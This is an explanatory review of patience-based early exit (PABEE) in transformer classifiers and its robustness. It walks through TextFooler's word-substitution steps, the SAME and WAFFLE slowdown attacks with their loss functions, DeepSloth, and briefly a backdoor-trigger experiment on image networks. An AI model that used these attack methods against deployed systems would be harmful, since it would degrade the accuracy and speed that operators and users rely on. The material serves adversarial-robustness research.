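# Does patience-based early exit make transformers more robust to adversarial inputs?

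## How patience-based early exit works and what robustness means here

Patience-based early exit lets a neural network answer before it has run all of its layers. It applies to transformers, the kind of network behind most current language models, when they classify text, such as by labelling film reviews positive or negative or judging whether one sentence follows from another. After each layer, a small classifier predicts a label from the network's intermediate state. When several classifiers in a row predict the same label, the network stops and returns that label. *BERT Loses Patience* (Zhou, Xu and colleagues, 2020) introduced the method, called PABEE, to speed up inference, since easy inputs rarely need the whole network.

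Zhou and colleagues also reported that when an attacker reworded test sentences to trick the model, the version with early exit kept more of its correct answers than the same model without it. The claim that early exit improves robustness is now common. *A Survey of Early Exit Deep Neural Networks in NLP* (Bajpai and Hanawal, 2025) lists robustness among the general advantages of early-exit models and cites Zhou and colleagues for it. Other researchers have built slowdown attacks, which alter an input so that the model runs more layers. Work on these attacks measures how much computation an attacker can add, while Zhou and colleagues measured how often the model's answers stayed correct.

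### A classifier at every layer

A transformer splits a text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and turns each token into a vector of numbers, its embedding. The vectors then pass through a stack of layers. Each layer computes new vectors, called its hidden state, from the old ones. We write this as hᵢ = Lᵢ(hᵢ₋₁), where Lᵢ is the i-th layer and h₀ is the embedding of the input. BERT-base, a standard model in this literature, and ALBERT-base, which Zhou and colleagues used for their main experiments, both have 12 layers. ALBERT-base shares weights between its layers and has 12 million parameters, compared with BERT-base's 108 million. Ordinarily, a single classifier uses only the last hidden state to compute a probability for each label.

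A multi-exit transformer has a classifier at every layer, so each layer i produces a prediction yᵢ = Cᵢ(hᵢ) from its hidden state hᵢ. The added classifiers are called internal classifiers, and the pretrained model they are attached to is called the backbone. In PABEE, each internal classifier is a single linear layer that computes a weighted sum of the hidden state's values for each label and converts the sums into probabilities. Together, the internal classifiers add fewer than 40,000 parameters.

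Early layers are often enough to classify an image. Kaya, Hong and Dumitras (2018), in *Shallow-Deep Networks*, attached internal classifiers to image-recognition networks and found that 95% of the images in CIFAR-10, a standard test set with ten categories, did not need the network's full depth, nor did 69% of those in Tiny ImageNet, which has 200 categories. They called the surplus computation "overthinking" and showed that it can cause errors as well as waste time. In up to half of a network's errors, some internal classifier had the right label before later layers replaced it with a wrong one. Zhou and colleagues saw a similar effect in ALBERT on a paraphrase-detection task, where the error rate rose after layer 10 while the model's predictions kept becoming more confident.

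The internal classifiers need training. For classifier j the loss Lⱼ is the cross-entropy, which is minus the logarithm of the probability that the classifier gives to the correct label. It is close to zero when nearly all the probability sits on the right label, and it grows without limit as that probability shrinks. Zhou and colleagues minimise a weighted average over all n classifiers:

$$\mathcal{L} = \frac{\sum_{j=1}^{n} j\,\mathcal{L}_j}{\sum_{j=1}^{n} j}$$

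With 12 layers, the denominator is 78, so the last classifier carries 12/78 (about 15%) of the weight, the first carries 1.3%, and the upper six together carry 73%. The weights increase with the computation needed to reach each classifier, an idea that Zhou and colleagues took from Kaya and colleagues.

This is joint training, in which the steps that fit the classifiers also adjust the backbone. The main alternative is the two-stage method that Xin, Tang and colleagues (2020) used for *DeeBERT*, an early-exit version of BERT. They fine-tuned the backbone and its last classifier in the usual way, froze both, and then trained the other classifiers on the frozen hidden states. This preserves the final layer's accuracy but, as they acknowledge, makes the intermediate layers somewhat less accurate.

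A jointly trained PABEE model and a normally fine-tuned ALBERT differ in both their weights and when they stop, so comparing their robustness mixes two effects. Comparing exit rules on the same trained classifiers better isolates the effect of the rule. Zhou and colleagues compared every rule this way in their speed and accuracy benchmarks.

### Two families of exit rule

An exit rule is the test that determines, after each layer, whether to stop. Confidence-based exit applies the test to one classifier at a time. Teerapittayanon, McDanel and Kung (2017), in *BranchyNet*, an early-exit design for image networks, measured confidence by the entropy of the classifier's output:

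$$H(y) = -\sum_{c} y_c \log y_c$$

Here y꜀ is the probability of label c. (The BranchyNet paper prints the formula without the minus sign; *DistrEE* (2025), a later paper on early exit across edge devices, includes it.) Entropy is high when the probabilities are nearly equal and low when one label has almost all of the probability. With two labels and natural logarithms, a 50/50 output has an entropy of 0.69 and a 95/5 output about 0.20. Each exit has its own threshold. If the entropy is below it, the network returns that exit's prediction, and otherwise the input goes on to the next exit. The last exit returns a prediction whatever the entropy.

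Xin and colleagues applied the entropy rule to BERT, using one threshold for all layers. A higher threshold makes the model faster but less accurate. Kaya and colleagues used a simpler rule: the network stops as soon as a classifier's highest class probability exceeds a value q. If no classifier exceeds q, the network uses the most confident classifier's answer.

Zhou and colleagues object that probabilities of this kind are a poor guide because neural networks tend to be over-confident in one label. A single over-confident classifier at a low layer can end the computation with a wrong answer. They also observed that confidence and error rose together in ALBERT's top layers, which supports their objection.

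Patience-based exit checks only whether the top label has stayed the same from layer to layer, regardless of its probability. Seven classifiers in a row that give the same label a probability of 51% end the computation just as seven at 99% would. The rule also works for regression, where the output is a single number and there is no distribution from which to compute entropy. In that case, the prediction counts as unchanged if it has moved by less than a fixed amount.

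Bajpai and Hanawal's survey lists other kinds of exit rules, including some that compare successive hidden states and some that take a weighted vote. In *A Survey on Dynamic Neural Networks for Natural Language Processing*, Xu and McAuley (2022), who had both worked on PABEE, count patience itself as an ensemble method because several classifiers contribute to each answer.

### The patience counter

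PABEE keeps a counter. For classification the update after layer i is

$$cnt_i = \begin{cases} cnt_{i-1} + 1 & \text{if } \arg\max(y_i) = \arg\max(y_{i-1}) \\ 0 & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

where argmax picks the label with the highest probability. At layer 1 there is no earlier prediction to compare with, so the counter stands at 0. The model stops at the layer where the counter reaches t, the patience, which the user sets in advance. If that never happens, the final classifier answers alone, whatever the earlier ones predicted.

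Take t = 2 and suppose that the internal classifiers predict A, B, B, B:

| Layer | Predicted label | Counter | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | A | 0 | continue |
| 2 | B | 0 (the label changed) | continue |
| 3 | B | 1 | continue |
| 4 | B | 2 | stop and answer B |

If the classifier at layer 1 had given A a probability of 0.95, a confidence rule with q = 0.9 would have stopped there and predicted A. The patience rule runs three more layers and predicts B, which avoids an error if the correct label is B but causes one if it is A.

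The counter counts repeated predictions, so an exit needs t + 1 classifiers in a row to agree. Accounts of PABEE are sometimes unclear about this. Xu and McAuley, for instance, describe the model as exiting when k classifiers in a row agree, which is off by one if k is the patience in the formula. The difference changes the maximum speed-up. Zhou and colleagues set t = 6 on 12-layer models in their overall comparison. The counter is 0 at layer 1 and rises by at most one per layer, so no input can exit before layer 7. The speed-up, which is the total number of layers divided by the number computed, therefore cannot exceed 12/7, or about 1.71.

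The 12-layer ALBERT model had an average speed-up of 1.57 across the tasks tested, or about 7.6 layers per input, so the typical input must have exited at layer 7 or soon after. Lower patience raises the maximum speed-up (t = 3 would allow a speed-up of 3) but lets more inputs exit when classifiers agree by chance. Very high patience sends more inputs to the final classifier, which is prone to overthinking. ALBERT's accuracy peaked at a patience of 6 or 7.

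A single change of label in the middle of the stack can eliminate the saving, and slowdown attacks exploit this. With t = 6, a change at layer 2 delays the earliest exit by one layer, to layer 8. A change at layer 6 delays it to layer 12, which leaves no saving.

### How an attacker alters a text

An adversarial input is a normal input altered slightly so that the model's output changes, although a human would still give the same answer. In images, an attacker can shift every pixel by an amount too small to see. Words can't be adjusted this gradually, so attackers on text replace whole words with near-synonyms or alter single characters to look like typing errors, while trying to keep the meaning intact.

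Attackers also differ in what they know about the model. In a white-box attack, the attacker has the model's weights and can compute gradients, which measure how strongly each part of the input influences the output. A black-box attacker cannot see inside the model. In the version that matters most here, the attacker can submit texts and read the predicted label and its confidence score. A black-box attacker can also craft altered inputs on a substitute model and hope that they work on the target.

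Zhou and colleagues tested PABEE against TextFooler, a black-box word-substitution attack from Jin and colleagues' *Is BERT Really Robust?* (2019).

1. **Rank the words by importance.** TextFooler deletes one word at a time and queries the model on what remains. The importance of word wᵢ is the drop in the score of the correct label Y, or F_Y(X) − F_Y(X without wᵢ). If the deletion already flips the prediction, the rise in the new label's score counts too. Function words such as "the" and "when" drop off the list, because replacing them would wreck the grammar.
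2. **Collect synonyms.** For the most important word, the program looks up the 50 nearest words in a set of word vectors built for finding synonyms, with a minimum similarity of 0.7.
3. **Filter by part of speech.** Only candidates of the same word class as the original stay in.
4. **Filter by sentence similarity.** The program puts each remaining candidate into the sentence and compares the old and new versions with a separate sentence-encoding model. Candidates below a similarity threshold drop out.
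5. **Query the model again.** If any surviving candidate flips the prediction, TextFooler takes the one closest in meaning to the original sentence and stops. If none does, it keeps the candidate that lowers the correct label's score the most and moves on to the next word in the ranking.

The attack fails if it runs out of words to replace. In one successful attack, a film review described characters in "contrived situations" who are "totally" estranged from reality. TextFooler changed these words to "engineered circumstances" and "fully", and the classifier's prediction flipped.

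TextFooler's success depends heavily on how it ranks words. When Jin and colleagues chose words at random instead, BERT's accuracy under attack on SNLI, a set of short sentence pairs for testing inference, was 59.2% rather than 4.0%. The ranking is computed from the confidence scores that the model returns. In a multi-exit model, these scores presumably come from whichever classifier gave the answer, and two successive queries may exit at different layers. TextFooler does not account for this, since it searches for a wrong label and has no information about the exit rule.

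TextFooler's altered texts are not always a fair test, because a word change can also change the correct answer. Jin and colleagues asked people to label original and altered texts, and the labels matched in 92% of cases for film reviews but only 85% for SNLI. Changing "kid" to "girl" is harmless in a review, but in SNLI, a premise that a kid is running does not establish that a girl is running. Some answers counted as errors are therefore correct for the altered text. This should affect defended and undefended models about equally, so it distorts absolute figures more than comparisons.

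### Two kinds of robustness and their measures

An attacker can try to make a multi-exit transformer answer wrongly or slowly. In *Dynamic Transformers Provide a False Sense of Efficiency*, Chen, Chen and colleagues (2023) therefore distinguish accuracy robustness (how well a model keeps giving correct labels on adversarial inputs) from efficiency robustness (how well it keeps its computational savings on them).

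Under the patience rule, an altered input can harm accuracy or speed without harming the other. Suppose the correct label is A and the patience t is 2. If an altered sentence makes the internal classifiers predict B, B, B, the model exits at layer 3, as early as the rule allows, with the wrong answer. If another alteration makes the predictions alternate between A and B until the last classifier predicts A, the model gives the right answer but runs every layer.

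Accuracy robustness has two usual measures. After-attack accuracy is the share of test inputs that the model still classifies correctly once the attacker has altered them. It also counts inputs that the model got wrong before the attack, so it should be compared with the original accuracy. On SNLI, Jin and colleagues' TextFooler attack cut ordinary BERT's accuracy from 89.4% to 4.0%, turning about 95% of its correct answers into errors. Query count is the average number of times the attacker queried the model, and a higher count means the attack took more work. It grows with the length of the text (60 queries on SNLI, where sentences average 8 words, and 827 on Yelp reviews, which average 152), so counts are comparable only within one dataset.

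Both measures depend on the attack as well as the model. High after-attack accuracy shows that the attack's search failed to find damaging rewordings within its constraints, but a better search might have found some.

Researchers usually measure efficiency robustness by comparing the speed-up before and after an attack. Chen and colleagues also report the share of inputs that need at least 11 of the 12 layers, since an average can hide a group of very slow inputs. Layer counts are useful because they do not vary with the hardware. For DeeBERT, Xin and colleagues found a roughly linear relationship between a layer-based estimate of savings and measured running time. However, Xu and McAuley warn that layer counts leave out the computation used by the internal classifiers, which can mislead when the exit mechanism is elaborate. The savings also depend on the model handling one input at a time,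 because in a batch, inputs that have finished must wait for the slowest one.

The other measure, efficacy, comes from work on images. *A Panda?* (Hong, Kaya and colleagues, 2020) plots the fraction of test inputs that have exited against the fraction of the model's full computation used, and defines efficacy as the area under that curve. It is close to 1 if most inputs exit very early and 0 if the model never uses its early exits. Apart from small differences in how one interpolates between layers, efficacy equals 1 minus the average share of the full computation that the model uses, which links it to speed-up. PABEE with 12 layers and t = 6 can reach an efficacy of at most about 0.42, when every input exits at layer 7, and the measured speed-up of 1.57 corresponds to roughly 0.36. A low score for such a model on clean text therefore results from the patience setting, and the evidence of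 an attack is a change from that score.

Hong and colleagues' measurements show that a network can lose accuracy under attack without slowing down. They ran existing white-box attacks, designed only to cause misclassification, on image networks with confidence-based exits. One variant, built for multi-exit models, targets the classifiers together. It cut a ResNet-56 network's accuracy from 87% to 1% but raised its efficacy from 0.52 to 0.82, making it considerably faster. The standard version of the same attack had the opposite effect on the speed of another network, VGG-16, lowering its efficacy from 0.77 to 0.55. For text models, Chen and colleagues found that attacks aimed at accuracy did little to slow the model down and sometimes sped it up. A model's speed under TextFooler is therefore weak evidence of its speed under an attack meant to slow it down, and its accuracy after a TextFooler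 attack is no evidence of that speed.

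## The case that agreement between classifiers resists attack

Zhou and colleagues gave two reasons why patience-based exit should keep a model's answers correct under attack. First, later layers sometimes replace a correct answer with a wrong one, and stopping early prevents this. Second, an attacker has to fool several classifiers in a row. When they attacked PABEE, their patience-based method, with TextFooler, it kept more correct answers than ordinary ALBERT or a confidence-based exit on every dataset they tried.

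### Later layers can overturn a correct answer

The overthinking argument comes from Kaya and colleagues' work on image networks. In one of their networks, VGG-16, the final classifier labelled 59% of the Tiny ImageNet test images correctly. For 75% of the images, at least one classifier, internal or final, gave the right label. So for about 16% of the images, an internal classifier was right and the final one was wrong.

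To see why, Kaya and colleagues took images that only the first internal classifier got right and highlighted the parts that most influenced each prediction. For an image of a banana with its top exposed, the first classifier relied on the banana's general shape, but the exposed top led the final classifier to predict "ice cream". They suggest that later layers pick up finer details, some of them irrelevant to the label.

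If later layers rely more on an input's details, a small adversarial change might do most of its damage there, because it alters those details but leaves the broad features alone. A model that answers before reaching those layers would avoid that damage.

Kaya and colleagues found an attack that behaves this way, although it was a backdoor attack, in which whoever trains the network teaches it to give a chosen answer whenever a secret trigger appears. Their trigger was a small white square in the corner of the image, and the chosen answer was "dog". The fourth internal classifier got 87% of the triggered images right, the fifth 76%, the sixth 38% and the final classifier only 12%. Letting the network exit early, at a confidence threshold of 0.8, raised accuracy on triggered images from 12% to 84%.

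The recovery is striking, but the attacker in this experiment was at a disadvantage because the network had only a final classifier when the backdoor was inserted. Kaya and colleagues attached the internal classifiers afterwards, without changing the network's own weights. TextFooler, however, queries the finished model with its exits in place and keeps rewording the input until the answer changes.

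For text, the 2020 paper's evidence of overthinking is more limited, consisting mainly of ALBERT's error curve on the paraphrase dataset MRPC, where errors increased after layer 10. Zhou and colleagues compared this to overfitting, in which a model keeps improving on its training data while getting worse on new data. The usual remedy is early stopping, which ends training once performance on held-out data has stopped improving for a while, and PABEE applies the same idea to layers. But the curve covers only clean text from one dataset. It shows that later layers can hurt accuracy, but not that TextFooler's word changes cause errors in those layers.

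Zhou and colleagues also wrote that recent studies attribute adversarial vulnerability partly to overthinking. They cited Kaya and colleagues, whose evidence is the backdoor result, and *Triple Wins* (Hu, Chen and colleagues, 2020), which instead argues from ensembles and model capacity.

A more recent version of the argument concerns large language models whose prompts contain harmful context, meaning material that misleads the model. In *Controlling the Risk of Corrupted Contexts for Language Models via Early-Exiting* (2025), overthinking occurred on all tasks. When the context was harmful, a model with early exits was more accurate than the full model on most datasets and for a broad range of exit thresholds. These results are good evidence that stopping early can limit the damage from misleading input, but weaker evidence for the claim about TextFooler, which adapts each rewording to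 the model's responses.

The overthinking argument may also favour patience over confidence as an exit rule. In Kaya and colleagues' networks, when a classifier predicted the right label and a later one got it wrong, average confidence in the right label was only about 0.3, compared with 0.6 for other correct predictions. Many of these images therefore did not exit early under the confidence rule. The patience rule ignores confidence, so it could in principle exit with the right label if t + 1 consecutive classifiers predict it. That may not happen often, because the internal classifiers also tended to disagree on these images.

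### Fooling several classifiers at once

The ensemble argument is more specific to patience. A confidence-based model exits as soon as one classifier is confident enough, so an attacker only needs to make one classifier confident in the wrong label. With a patience of 6, a wrong early exit requires seven consecutive classifiers to predict the same wrong label for the same reworded text. Zhou and colleagues add that the classifiers "may exploit different features", in which case a synonym that misleads one might not mislead its neighbours. They liken this to earlier defences that combined several separate networks.

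*Early Exiting with Ensemble Internal Classifiers* (2021) also treats patience as an ensemble strategy, and states that the classifiers in a good ensemble should be as accurate and as diverse as possible. PABEE's training loss rewards each classifier's accuracy but has no term for diversity. Zhou and colleagues did not measure how much the classifiers' features differ, so this part of the argument is a conjecture.

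The argument also has a gap, because the final classifier decides alone whenever the model never reaches its patience. With 12 layers and t = 6, an exit requires seven matching labels in a row, so an attacker could succeed by fooling only two classifiers, the last one and any one of those at layers 5, 6 and 7. For example, if only the classifiers at layers 6 and 12 are wrong, layers 1 to 5 produce five correct labels in a row, and so do layers 7 to 11. Neither run is long enough for an exit, so the final classifier decides, and it is wrong. This pattern may be rare in practice if neighbouring classifiers tend to make the same mistakes.

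### The TextFooler experiment

Zhou and colleagues used TextFooler as a black-box attack on three versions of ALBERT-base: the ordinary model, one with the confidence-based exit rule from Kaya and colleagues' Shallow-Deep Networks, and one with PABEE. They tested each version on SNLI, Yelp reviews and MNLI, a set of sentence pairs from several genres. MNLI has two test sets, with "matched" pairs from the same genres as the training data and "mismatched" pairs from different ones.

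The success rate in the table below is the share of initially correct answers that the attack turned into errors, calculated from the two accuracy columns.

| Dataset | Model | Accuracy before attack (%) | After-attack accuracy (%) | Attack success rate (%) | Average queries |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SNLI | ALBERT | 89.6 | 5.5 | 93.9 | 58 |
| | Shallow-Deep | 89.4 | 9.2 | 89.7 | 64 |
| | PABEE | 89.9 | 19.3 | 78.5 | 75 |
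| MNLI-matched | ALBERT | 84.1 | 9.8 | 88.3 | 80 |
| | Shallow-Deep | 82.2 | 15.4 | 81.3 | 82 |
| | PABEE | 85.0 | 30.2 | 64.5 | 88 |
| MNLI-mismatched | ALBERT | 83.2 | 7.9 | 90.5 | 86 |
| | Shallow-Deep | 80.5 | 13.8 | 82.9 | 86 |
| | PABEE | 84.8 | 25.6 | 69.8 | 93 |
| Yelp | ALBERT | 97.2 | 7.3 | 92.5 | 841 |
| | Shallow-Deep | 97.2 | 11.4 | 88.3 | 870 |
| | PABEE | 97.4 | 18.1 | 81.4 | 897 |

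PABEE came first on every test set, leading ALBERT by 10.8 to 20.4 percentage points. Chance in the choice of test texts is unlikely to explain that lead. Jin and colleagues used 1,000 examples per dataset, and Zhou and colleagues used the same preprocessed data. If Zhou and colleagues attacked all 1,000, the standard error on each after-attack figure is only about 0.7 to 1.5 points. Variation between training runs is harder to rule out, because they reported the median of five runs for their main accuracy tests but don't mention repeated runs for the attack.

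The ALBERT baseline also looks normal, so PABEE's advantage does not come from comparison with an unusually weak baseline. When Jin and colleagues attacked ordinary BERT, its accuracy fell to 4.0% on SNLI, 9.6% and 8.3% on the two MNLI sets, and 6.6% on Yelp, all within about 1.5 points of the ALBERT figures.

PABEE also compares well with a standard defence. In a preliminary experiment, Jin and colleagues retrained BERT on a mixture of normal and adversarial texts, which raised its after-attack accuracy on SNLI from 4.0% to 8.3%. PABEE gained 13.8 points over ALBERT on the same dataset without training on adversarial text. The models differ, so the comparison is rough, but it helps explain why the result attracted notice.

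### How large the advantage was

Zhou and colleagues describe the result as defending against more than three times as many attacks on the sentence-pair tasks and twice as many on Yelp. These ratios are accurate. On MNLI-matched, for example, after-attack accuracy rose from 9.8% with ALBERT to 30.2% with PABEE. The ratios look large partly because ALBERT's after-attack accuracy was so close to zero. The attack success rate on MNLI-matched fell from about 88% to 64%, a relative drop of 27%, and the relative drop on Yelp was 12%. TextFooler still overturned most of PABEE's correct answers on every test set.

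They also report that PABEE increased the number of queries "by a large margin". On SNLI, the average rose from 58 to 75, or 29%. The increases were much smaller on the other test sets, at 10% on MNLI-matched (80 to 88), 8% on MNLI-mismatched (86 to 93) and 7% on Yelp (841 to 897). Another 56 queries would probably make little difference to an attacker who can already send 841 for one review.

The query counts are probably not independent evidence of robustness either. TextFooler stops as soon as the model gives a wrong answer, whereas a failed attack tries every word on its list. If the averages include failed attacks, a model that resists more often will have a higher count for that reason alone.

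The number of queries per successful attack may be a fairer measure of the attacker's effort. Again assuming that the averages include failures, this is the average query count divided by the success rate. With PABEE, it rises from about 91 to 136 on MNLI-matched, an increase of about 50%. The increase is similar on SNLI, about 40% on MNLI-mismatched and 21% on Yelp. By this measure, PABEE made the attack noticeably harder, though anyone with unrestricted access to the model could still easily make that many queries.

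### What the comparison with Shallow-Deep isolates

Comparing PABEE with the Shallow-Deep version helps separate the effect of PABEE's exit rule from that of its joint training. If both exit rules used the same trained classifiers here, as they did in the speed and accuracy benchmarks, the gap between the two cannot come from training.

On MNLI-matched, Shallow-Deep kept 5.6 points more accuracy than ALBERT, and PABEE kept 14.8 points more than Shallow-Deep. Across the four test sets, Shallow-Deep achieved between 27% and 38% of PABEE's gain over ALBERT. That share could come from joint training, early stopping or both. The rest, which is more than half on every test set, depends on replacing the confidence rule with the patience rule.

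Avoiding overthinking does not seem to fully explain PABEE's robustness. On the main benchmarks, Shallow-Deep had an average speed-up of 1.95, equivalent to running about 6.2 of the 12 layers, compared with 7.6 for PABEE. If skipping the later layers were the main source of robustness, Shallow-Deep should have been at least as robust as PABEE. It was much less robust, which suggests that agreement between classifiers matters more than early stopping. Zhou and colleagues similarly conclude that Shallow-Deep avoids overthinking but remains vulnerable because it relies on a single classifier.

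Yet part of PABEE's lead over Shallow-Deep could also come from exiting later. A patience of 6 prevents any exit before layer 7, while a confidence rule can stop at layer 1. The earliest classifiers tend to be less accurate, and Shallow-Deep was already 2.8 points behind PABEE on MNLI-matched before the attack. A confidence threshold tuned to PABEE's average depth, or a model that always stops at layer 7, would have tested this explanation. The paper includes neither, and it does not report where the models exited under attack.

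### What remained untested

Zhou and colleagues tested PABEE only against TextFooler. It was among the strongest attacks available, but *A Context Aware Approach for Generating Natural Language Attacks* (2020) presented a stronger one by the end of the same year. Compared with TextFooler, the new attack reduced after-attack accuracy by 15% on average across its target models while changing fewer words. PABEE's after-attack accuracy of 30.2% on MNLI-matched is therefore best read as an upper limit on its accuracy against a stronger attack. Zhou and colleagues also did not test misspellings, white-box attacks or adversarial texts crafted on another model.

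"BERT Loses Patience" reports no test of an attack designed with the exit rule in mind. When TextFooler ranks words, two of its queries may exit at different layers, and the change in confidence score may reflect the change of classifier more than the change of word. The attack could then choose poor words to replace, which would raise after-attack accuracy without making the model harder to fool. It is unknown how much of PABEE's advantage comes from this effect.

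Zhou and colleagues also don't report how patience affects accuracy under attack. They give t = 6 as the setting for their main benchmarks, but they report only one set of attack results and don't state the patience used. Varying the patience would have tested the ensemble argument directly. At t = 1, the model stops after two matching predictions. At t = 11, a 12-layer model can reach its patience only at the last layer, so its answer is always the final classifier's. If agreement protects the model, after-attack accuracy should be highest somewhere between these settings. The t = 11 model would also serve as a control for joint training, because it has PABEE's weights but never exits early.

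Finally, all the attack results are for ALBERT-base. The same paper applies PABEE to BERT-base and the 24-layer ALBERT-large, but only on clean text, where PABEE slightly improved ALBERT's accuracy and slightly reduced BERT's (from 84.5% to 83.6% on MNLI). Zhou and colleagues suspect that BERT's intermediate layers are less suited to internal classifiers because they were never connected to an output layer in pretraining. If so, BERT's classifiers might also make a weaker ensemble under attack.

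### How later papers used the result

Two of PABEE's creators, Xu and McAuley, repeated the finding in their 2022 survey and again attributed it to the ensemble effect. Bajpai and Hanawal extended it to early-exit models in general, arguing that predictions from different layers reduce the effect of an adversarial change.

The experiment doesn't support such a broad claim. Many early-exit models use a confidence rule that considers one classifier at a time, so the ensemble explanation doesn't apply to them. The one confidence-based model in the experiment, Shallow-Deep, gained 3.7 to 5.9 points over ALBERT, and some of that may have come from its training. Elsewhere in the survey, Bajpai and Hanawal warn that using several classifiers can increase the risk of error, because any of them may be wrong.

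No independent group appears to have repeated the full comparison between ALBERT, Shallow-Deep and PABEE. Coalson, Ritter and colleagues came closest in *BERT Lost Patience Won't Be Robust to Adversarial Slowdown* (2023). They ran TextFooler on PABEE with ALBERT-base, and its MNLI accuracy fell from 83% to 25%. The 25% is close to the 2020 figures of 30.2% and 25.6%. Their comparison covers three multi-exit models and no ordinary ALBERT, so it supports PABEE's reported after-attack accuracy but cannot confirm its advantage over a model without exits.

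## The case that the exit rule is itself a weak point

An ordinary transformer runs every layer on every input, so an attacker who alters a text can change the answer but not the number of layers used. In a multi-exit transformer, that number depends on the text, which gives the attacker a second target. At a patience of 6, a single change in the predicted label in PABEE's middle layers can make the model run to the last layer, whether or not its final answer is right.

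Two attacks published in 2023, SAME (Chen and colleagues) and WAFFLE (Coalson and colleagues), exploit this weakness. Each eliminated most of PABEE's computational savings. Both use the central idea of an earlier attack on image networks.

### Slowing down image networks

Attacks on accuracy are usually poor at slowing a network down. They drive it towards a confident wrong answer, and a confidence rule exits as readily on a wrong label as on a right one. Hong and colleagues therefore gave their attack, DeepSloth, a different goal. It searches for a small change v to an image x that makes every internal classifier as unsure as possible:

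$$\min_{v}\ \sum_{i<K} \mathrm{CE}\big(F_i(x+v),\,u\big)\quad\text{subject to}\quad \lVert v\rVert_\infty \le 0.03$$

Here Fᵢ is the output of the i-th of K classifiers, u is the uniform distribution (every label equally likely), and CE is the cross-entropy between them. The attack follows the gradient in small steps, and no pixel may change by more than about 3% of its range.

A uniform output has the lowest possible confidence and the highest possible entropy, so it fails both kinds of confidence-based test. On CIFAR-10, DeepSloth cut the efficacy of a VGG-16 network from 0.77 to 0.01. Accuracy also fell, from 88% to 13%, but the slowdown did not depend on that drop. When Hong and colleagues shifted the target slightly towards the correct label, accuracy stayed at 81% and efficacy was still only 0.02, so checking the answers alone would have revealed little.

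The delay matters most when an early exit also avoids sending data over a network. In one test, a small device ran the first part of a model and sent only the images with uncertain predictions to a cloud server. Normally the device sent 5% of the CIFAR-10 images, and the average delay was 0.5 milliseconds. Under DeepSloth it sent 96%, and the delay rose to about 11 milliseconds.

All of these networks used confidence or entropy to decide when to stop. The patience rule uses neither, so an attack on it has to make the classifiers disagree, and lowering their confidence alone might not be enough.

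### SAME: making neighbouring classifiers disagree

SAME attacks both families of exit rule with one loss function, which the attacker tries to make as small as possible. One part of it is DeepSloth's idea applied to text: the cross-entropy between each classifier's output and the uniform distribution. Chen and colleagues added a second part for patience. It assigns each layer i a target label gᵢ that always differs from the target of the layer before:

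$$g_i = \begin{cases} \text{the top label of } y_i & \text{if it differs from } g_{i-1} \\ \text{the second-ranked label of } y_i & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

The starting value g₀ is the first classifier's prediction on the original text. The patience loss is the sum of the cross-entropies between each output yᵢ and its target.

Suppose there are two labels and all 12 classifiers predict A. Then g₀ is A, and the targets for layers 1 to 12 alternate between B and A, starting with B. Six classifiers already match their targets, so the attack has to flip the other six. With three or more labels the rule is less demanding, because a classifier's prediction doesn't have to change if its top label already differs from the previous target.

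Perfect alternation is more than the attacker needs. To stop a model with n layers from exiting before the last one, the predicted label has to change at least

$$\left\lceil \frac{n-1}{t} \right\rceil - 1$$

times. For 12 layers that is one change at t = 6, three at t = 3 and five at t = 2. A low patience therefore makes the model faster and also forces a slowdown attacker to flip more predictions.

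SAME adds the two losses with a weight for each layer. If the text currently exits at layer e, every layer before e gets the same fixed weight α, and each layer i from e onwards gets the weight β^(i−e). These later weights grow exponentially (1, 2, 4, 8 and so on if β = 2). The search therefore concentrates on the exits the text has not yet passed, and the weights shift as the exit moves deeper.

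The search is white-box. SAME uses the gradient of the combined loss to find the most influential words, and generates 100 altered versions of the text at each step. SAME-Char makes small misspellings by swapping, inserting or deleting letters, or by replacing them with look-alikes. SAME-Word replaces whole words, using the gradient to find candidate replacements. SAME then runs the model on the altered texts, keeps the five that exit latest and repeats. It may change at most 10% of the words.

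A single misspelling can be enough to disrupt early exit. SAME changed "but" to "bujt" in a review from the sentiment dataset SST-2, which said that a film may appear naked in its narrative form but goes deeper than that. Chen and colleagues suggest that the misspelling makes it harder for early layers to detect that the second half of the sentence reverses the first.

The patience loss caused most of the drop in PABEE's speed-up. For a BERT model on SST-2, it alone cut the speed-up from 1.98 to 1.15, and adding the uniform loss and the layer weights cut it to 1.08.

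SAME's word replacements do not have to be synonyms. Chen and colleagues used a separate language model to compare the altered SST-2 sentences with the originals, and found an average cosine similarity of 0.89 for the word version and 0.96 for the character version. They acknowledge that some changes may be noticeable. This weakens the claim that the attack is hard to spot, but the attack still makes the model run extra layers.

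### WAFFLE: making every classifier unsure

WAFFLE has no special term for patience. Coalson and colleagues score an altered text x′ by how close the outputs of the K internal classifiers are to uniform:

$$s(x') = \frac{1}{K}\sum_{i=1}^{K}\left(1 - \frac{\lVert F_i(x') - u\rVert_1}{N-1}\right)$$

N is the number of labels, and the double bars mean the sum of the absolute differences between the two sets of probabilities. The paper prints a sum over classifiers, but the formula here uses an average because the paper gives the range as 0 to 1. With two labels, a classifier split 51/49 contributes 0.98 and one split 95/5 contributes 0.10.

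Coalson and colleagues added this score to two existing attacks, TextFooler and A2T. Their version of TextFooler follows the same steps as the original but searches for a higher score instead of a wrong label, and it stops once a replacement raises the score past a set threshold. A2T is a faster white-box attack that ranks all the words with a single gradient computation and considers 20 synonyms for each.

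Near-uniform outputs can defeat a rule that ignores confidence because the top label depends on which probability is larger, however small the difference. If a classifier gives label A 95%, only a big shift will change the prediction, but at 51%, the small differences that always exist between consecutive layers can change it.

If an attack made every classifier so unsure that each label was an independent coin toss, a 12-layer model with a patience of 6 would exit before the last layer less than 5% of the time. It would exit early 51% of the time with a patience of 3 and 86% with a patience of 2. Making the classifiers unsure is therefore enough to prevent most early exits when patience is high, but SAME's deliberate alternation should be more useful to an attacker when patience is low.

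Real classifiers do not choose labels at random. If all twelve favoured the same label by only 51% to 49%, the model would still exit at layer 7. Experiments are therefore needed to show whether low confidence leads the classifiers to disagree.

The TextFooler version of the attack needs more access than a black-box attacker would normally have, although Coalson and colleagues treat it as black-box. Its score uses the probabilities from every internal classifier, including those after the layer where the model would have stopped. A deployed model would normally return only one answer and one set of probabilities.

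### How much speed the attacks removed

Chen and colleagues tested models at two settings, which let early exit lower performance on clean text by up to 2% or up to 4%. At the 2% setting, PABEE with ALBERT-base had a speed-up of 2.67 on SST-2, and SAME-Word cut it to 1.26. A speed-up of 1 means no saving, so the gain fell from 1.67 to 0.26, a loss of 84%. On average across the tasks in the GLUE benchmark, SAME removed 85% of the gain from PABEE models and 75% from DeeBERT models, which use an entropy rule.

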